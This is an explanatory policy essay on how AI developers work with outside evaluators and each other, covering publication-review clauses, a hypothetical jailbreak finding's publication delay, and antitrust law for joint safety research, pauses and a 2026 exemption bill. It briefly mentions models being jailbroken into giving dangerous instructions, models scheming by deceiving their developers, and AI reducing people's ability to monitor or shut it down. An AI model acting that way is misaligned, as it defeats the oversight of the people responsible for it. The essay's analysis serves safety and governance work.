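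Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't make all the relevant information public because some would help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

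OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but judged that the agreements gave less than the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. METR now has arrangements with both companies.

Evaluators also have to be independent of the companies that let them in. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic has a similar rule against evaluators owning shares in the company they evaluate. But one of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, agreed in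 December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and help its clients adopt it. That looks like the kind of business tie the letter warns against, even if different people at Accenture do the evaluating.

Nonprofit evaluators have critics too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some of them for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science behind their methods.

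Even a capable and independent evaluator may have little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little in that case. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove in public reports. A vague finding of "no major concerns" would be harder to present as proof of safety if readers could see which claims the evaluators had checked.

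### Does company money delay papers?

Universities have worked with drug companies and manufacturers for much longer than with AI developers, and researchers have tried to measure the effect on publication. In a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists that David Blumenthal and colleagues published in 1997, 20 percent had delayed a publication by more than six months. Of these, 28 percent had done so to slow the spread of undesired results, or between 5 and 6 percent of everyone surveyed. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014) reports that in a 2006 follow-up, 5 percent of American life scientists with industry funding had held back undesired results for more than six months, compared with 1 percent of those without it.

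The difference is large in relative terms, but most industry-funded scientists reported no such delay. The difference also doesn't prove that the companies caused the delays. The 1997 survey deliberately counted self-censorship along with delays that sponsors imposed, and scientists who are already more secretive may be more likely to take company money. *Delay and Secrecy* (Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, 2015) tried to account for this self-selection using data on German academics, and still found strong evidence that industry sponsorship threatens disclosure.

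When researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found that Synthroid, a thyroid drug, worked no better than generic versions, its maker, Boots Pharmaceutical, tried to prevent them from publishing. AI developers might want to stop similar studies. Most research universities in the United States and Canada now limit publication delays, usually to less than six months, and allow them only to protect a sponsor's confidential information or prepare patent applications.

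Other countries give companies more control. Kneller and colleagues found that Japanese companies could censor academic papers from most joint projects. One set of British template contracts lets a sponsor control publication if it pays the full cost of the research. Companies interviewed in four countries, 90 in all, reported that disputes over publication were frequent in narrowly focused projects and rare in exploratory ones. Testing one developer's model for a specific weakness is a very narrow project, so it may be prone to such disputes.

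Formal limits on review time don't prevent every delay. A scientist quoted in *How Do Scientists Define Openness?* said that industry partners typically had 30 to 60 days to check a paper, "but there are delaying tactics." A two-month delay also matters more in AI research than in many other fields, because the model studied may be out of date by the time the paper appears.

### What the European model agreement says

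Publication review is a partner's right to read, delay or object to a paper before it appears. DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024) has a detailed version. Partners in projects funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, use DESCA as a template, and BayFOR's *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026) calls it the de facto standard. BayFOR's list of key changes in the 2026 edition doesn't include the publication rules.

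During the project and for a year afterwards, a partner that wants to publish its own results must give the others at least 45 days' notice. They have 30 days to object in writing, and if nobody does, the paper can go ahead. A partner may object if publication would

- harm the protection of its results or its "background", meaning the knowledge and technology it brought to the project
- significantly harm its legitimate interests in those results or that background
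- reveal its confidential information.

The objection must include a precise request for changes. The partners then have to discuss it, and the one that objected can ask for a delay of up to 90 days. After that, the paper can appear if the authors have addressed the objection. Partners can change all these numbers. The EU's grant rules allow only 15 days by default.

Under a separate, stricter clause, nobody may publish another partner's unpublished results or background without that partner's written approval, and this restriction has no time limit. Partners must also keep confidential information secret for five years after the EU's final payment. Information counts as confidential only if the partner sharing it marked it confidential at the time, or confirmed in writing that it was confidential within 15 days of sharing it orally.

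The agreement also tries to protect students from delays to their degrees. Partners must cooperate so that a student can submit and publish a thesis on time, although the confidentiality rules still apply.

### How AI developers control publication

Some developers have tightened the rules on what their own staff can publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said the company had blocked a paper that made Google's Gemini model look bad compared with its rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might have looked like a hostile act. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses, and said DeepMind first gives the affected company a chance to fix them.

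If the employee was right, rivalry can lead a developer to suppress bad news about a competitor as well as about itself. A developer that exposes a rival's weaknesses has to expect the same in return, so both may prefer to keep quiet.

Outside evaluators sometimes let a developer review their reports before publication in return for access. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its public report, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said the other reports on its website hadn't required this kind of approval. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company's internal results didn't contradict METR's findings, which METR couldn't check. Because METR disclosed these conditions, readers could take them into account.

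Researchers who test a public model without an agreement avoid publication review, but they have less protection. A developer's terms of use may forbid bypassing its safeguards, and the company can close the account of anyone who tries. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and report what they find responsibly. They also suggested that independent reviewers, such as universities, could vet people in advance, since developers could reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Also in 2024, the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt this kind of research from a law against bypassing digital locks, partly because the main obstacles were the companies' own accounts and terms.

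### Who could delay a paper about a weakness?

Suppose a university and two developers, A and B, are working together. A lets the university examine an unreleased model, and a university researcher finds a way to make it give dangerous instructions. The university sends its draft paper to both companies on March 1. If neither objects, the European agreement lets it publish on April 15. The table compares what could happen under that agreement and under a confidentiality agreement with no publication clause.

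| | European model agreement | Plain confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can delay the paper? | A, or B if the paper affects B's own material | Any company whose confidential information is in the paper |
| On what ground? | One of the three in the agreement, with a precise request for changes | The information is confidential |
| For how long? | Until June 29 at the latest, if the university has addressed the objection | Until the company consents or the duty of secrecy ends, which may take years |

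The June date assumes that A objects on March 31, its last possible day, and asks for the full 90 days. A could argue that publishing an attack before it has a fix would significantly harm its legitimate interests. This is a fair reason for a delay. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, also normally gives those companies 90 days to fix a problem. A would find it harder to argue that embarrassment justifies blocking the paper permanently, although the agreement doesn't define "legitimate interests."

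B can't object on A's behalf, and may be happy to see a competitor look bad, but it could object for its own sake if the same attack works on its model. If A has marked the details as confidential, B can't let its sales staff use the finding early, because the agreement allows partners to use confidential information only for the purpose for which they received it.

A could hold up the paper for longer than the 90-day limit. The university owns the finding because its own researcher made it, but the paper may not make sense without unpublished details of A's model, and A can refuse to approve those indefinitely. If one of A's employees had found the weakness, A would own the finding too. The partners could also disagree about whether the university has addressed A's objection. The agreement's suggested remedies are mediation, then arbitration or a court case, which could easily take longer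 than 90 days.

Under the plain confidentiality agreement, A wouldn't have to suggest changes or give a reason beyond secrecy. The university's best option might be to wait until A releases the model and then find the weakness again through the public interface. Many confidentiality agreements, like the European one, make an exception for information that a partner develops independently. But A could argue that the researcher knew where to look only because of her earlier access, so it would be better if the test were repeated by a colleague who never had that access.

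The university could avoid much of this by negotiating before it accepts access, because A has less reason to agree to terms once the university has found something. The university could ask for a set publication date that A can postpone only while fixing the weakness, and for a neutral expert to decide whether a disputed detail is dangerous to publish.

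## What does competition law let AI developers do together?

A developer and a university can agree in a contract on who may delay a paper. Two competing developers have less freedom, because some agreements between competitors are illegal. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, is meant to stop companies from colluding against their customers, and it has no general exception for collusion in a good cause.

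### Per se bans and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between companies, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Read literally, this would ban many ordinary contracts, since a company that promises all its output to one customer can't sell to anyone else. Courts therefore judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons.

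Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can respond that it also helps competition, for example by producing a better product. The plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Competition law doesn't accept some benefits as a justification for agreements between rivals. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault" on the law's basic policy (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). AI developers could probably defend joint research by saying that it makes their products safer, because a safer model is a better product. They would find it much harder to argue that they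 should compete less because competition makes AI dangerous.

Section 1 also requires an agreement. A developer doesn't make one by holding back its own model over worrying test results, even if its competitors later do the same. OpenAI's charter is harder to classify. In it, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help, which could turn the promise into an agreement.

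### Where joint safety work falls

No court seems to have ruled on joint safety work between AI developers, so the table applies general principles.

| Joint activity | Likely treatment | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Very little risk | Agreeing to hold papers back or to stop doing separate research |
| Sharing test methods and code | Rule of reason, low risk | Forbidding members to use other tests |
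| Testing each other's released models | Rule of reason, low risk | Exchanging prices, costs or launch dates along the way |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Rule of reason, more risk | Changing a launch plan after seeing what a competitor has |
| Sharing incident reports | Rule of reason, low risk if the reports are technical | Agreeing on which products to withdraw, and when |
| Agreeing to delay a release | Possibly illegal per se | Fixed terms and penalties for leaving |

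An agreement can break competition law even if it is called joint research. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. If the accusation was right, they cooperated in order to do less research, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model predicts when firms benefit little from each other's research.

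Agreeing to delay a release is the hardest case, and the legal risk depends on how the developers arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and its competitors then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the problem. Felstead compares several versions. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk, but competitors may not join the pause. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. A version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay another company's product.

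Developers can't easily design a pause that avoids this legal risk. To trust a pause, each developer would want firm commitments, proof that the others had stopped and a penalty for cheating. A plaintiff could use all of these as evidence of an illegal agreement.

A pause might still escape the outright ban. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in a 1984 case about college football that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. The college association lost even under that test. Developers would have a weaker version of the argument, since they already sell AI without agreeing on anything.

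### A law for joint research

Congress passed what is now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to encourage joint research, and extended it to joint production in 1993. The Act defines joint ventures broadly, including theoretical analysis, experiments, testing prototypes and exchanging research information. Much of the joint work that AI safety researchers want to do would fit this definition.

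The act guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason. It also lets the winning side recover its legal fees in some cases, and can limit damages to the amount that the plaintiffs actually lost. Normally, they get three times that amount. Suppose a project might cost customers $200 million, and a company's lawyers see a 5 percent chance of losing in court. The expected damages are

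0.05 × 3 × $200 million = $30 million

and under the act they fall to $10 million. This is a large reduction, but $10 million could still be more than a small safety project is worth to the company.

To get the limit on damages, partners must notify the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), within 90 days of signing a written agreement. They must name the members and describe the venture's aims, and the limit covers only what they have described. A consortium with a budget and a research plan could do this fairly easily. Schnabel and Crane object in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that this protection is less useful to a researcher who has just found a new attack and wants to call someone at another company.

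The act also doesn't protect agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a coordinated pause. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, as long as they have a time limit and a way to be reviewed.

### Guidance in the United States and Europe

Companies also used to have reassurance from guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the two agencies published in 2000. These included "safety zones" for agreements the agencies would normally not challenge. One zone covered joint research if at least three other independent groups were able and likely to do comparable work. A joint project between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have needed three such groups outside it to qualify.

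The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the law. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies later asked for public comments on a replacement, and in July 2026 they were still working on it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No new version seems to have appeared by early December. The old guidelines never bound the courts or stopped private lawsuits, so withdrawing them probably affected lawyers' confidence more than it changed what was legal.

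A company can still ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Schnabel and Crane say an answer often takes months.

The EU's rules are more definite. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25 percent. All the partners must have access to the final results, and they may not fix prices or, with some exceptions, limit output. An agreement between companies with a larger share isn't necessarily illegal, but the companies have to assess its legality themselves. The leading AI developers may well have too large a share for the exemption, depending on how regulators define the market.

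In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. But the Commission told the carmakers that some of their technical cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and jointly developed dosing software. By analogy, AI developers could probably share the software for a safety test but shouldn't agree on how safe to make their models.

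### Does the law really keep developers apart?

The best-known evidence that competition law discourages developers from working together comes from Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security quotes his testimony that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. He said they hadn't discussed how to counter it at all. Distillation is a serious problem for the companies. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff's office, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

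Schnabel and Crane add that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their companies' lawyers. They also cite a 2024 prediction by the Institute for Law & AI that cautious lawyers would prevent most contact between ordinary researchers at different companies.

Most of this evidence comes from people who want legal protection. The Forum's members would benefit from an exemption, and Schnabel and Crane helped to develop the proposal they defend. Nobody can check the off-the-record remarks. Companies can also cite legal advice as a polite excuse for not helping a competitor. Schnabel and Crane consider antitrust a central factor, but they concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

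Meserole's account is more convincing for distillation than it would be for safety research. All the big American developers want to stop others from copying their models, so rivalry doesn't explain well why they haven't discussed distillation, though it could easily explain why they don't share unreleased models. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in their 2025 cross-evaluation, but neither company would have wanted to show the other its next product anyway.

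The companies have also done a good deal together without an exemption. After the agencies withdrew the guidelines, the companies ran the cross-evaluation and their researchers published joint papers. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Developers that coordinate still risk being sued, however. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI said publicly the same day that they agreed. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four. The subscribers argue that a coordinated slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says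 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs may struggle to show that public replies to an essay amount to an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required more than evidence that companies behaved alike. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and it could make lawyers more cautious about research projects unrelated to a slowdown.

### The bill of July 2026

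On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the US Senate. Two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, introduced it there. The bill would protect joint work on six kinds of risk:

- theft or misuse of AI, including distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
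- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a large reduction in people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

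Companies could exchange information, staff, software and data to deal with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of a model, provided they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that, more likely than not, they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. At most an insubstantial part of the action could serve any other purpose. This could be difficult to prove, since a company that delays a flawed model also saves itself embarrassment. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. Even if the companies proved all this, a court could stop them if the government showed that their actions were likely to increase the risks overall, for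 example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

The rules for delays are looser in some ways. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but wouldn't need its permission. The bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay. It also keeps the notice secret from the public, so customers might never learn that a model was late because its developer had made a deal with a competitor.

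The bill had not become law by early December, and neither chamber seems to have passed it. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914* (2026) lists the House version as referred to the Judiciary Committee. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported that senators had earlier that year secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, but that exemption does not seem to have become law either.

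### The argument over an exemption

Schnabel and Crane base their case on cybersecurity. Companies once hesitated to warn each other about hackers because their lawyers feared antitrust trouble. In April 2014 the agencies announced that the law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing. But the agencies couldn't stop customers or state governments from suing, and in December 2015 Congress passed an exemption. They acknowledge that the exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but they think it made the law far clearer.

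Felstead also wants clearer protection but doesn't want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies. For pauses, he thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. He doesn't expect Congress to do this soon.

The opponents suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse," although they also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Ferguson, who said he was giving his personal opinion, told an audience to be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they wanted to keep new competitors out. The Republican senator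 Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

These critics may be rejecting different proposals. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Someone could reasonably support the waiver but oppose the exemption. The bill is closer to the waiver in the risks it covers, but it also allows coordinated delays.

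In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow down or coordinate new releases. Most opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries had often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because it is easier to change than a statute. That expert didn't want the agencies to trade competition against safety, however, since they might then do the same for other political goals. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber didn't name the experts or say how many answered, and its question didn't cover research.

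Guidance seems a sensible first step for research, because companies' lawyers could use it to see which contacts they can approve without a long review. It would help less with a coordinated pause, because the agencies can promise not to sue but can't make an agreement legal if the courts consider it illegal per se. Allowing developers to agree on a pause would therefore probably require Congress to act. Congress would then have to choose between letting the companies decide when to stop, as the bill does, and deciding for them.

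### Does ordinary alignment research need an exemption?

Most joint safety research probably doesn't restrict competition. Two developers that study why models deceive people, or write software to test for it, aren't agreeing to sell less or charge more. If they publish the results, their competitors benefit too. They would be wise not to discuss prices, costs or launch dates, and to stay free to do their own research. Developers planning a larger project could also notify the US antitrust agencies under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984.

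The bill wouldn't cover all of this research. Of the four areas OpenAI tested in the cross-evaluation, scheming fits best, because a model that deceives its developers is harder to control. Jailbreaking fits when, for example, it could help someone build a weapon. Hallucination mostly doesn't fit. If two developers studied scheming and hallucination in one project, they might not be able to show that it had the "exclusive purpose" the bill requires. They could split the project in two, or rely on ordinary law, as the developers in the 2025 cross-evaluation did.
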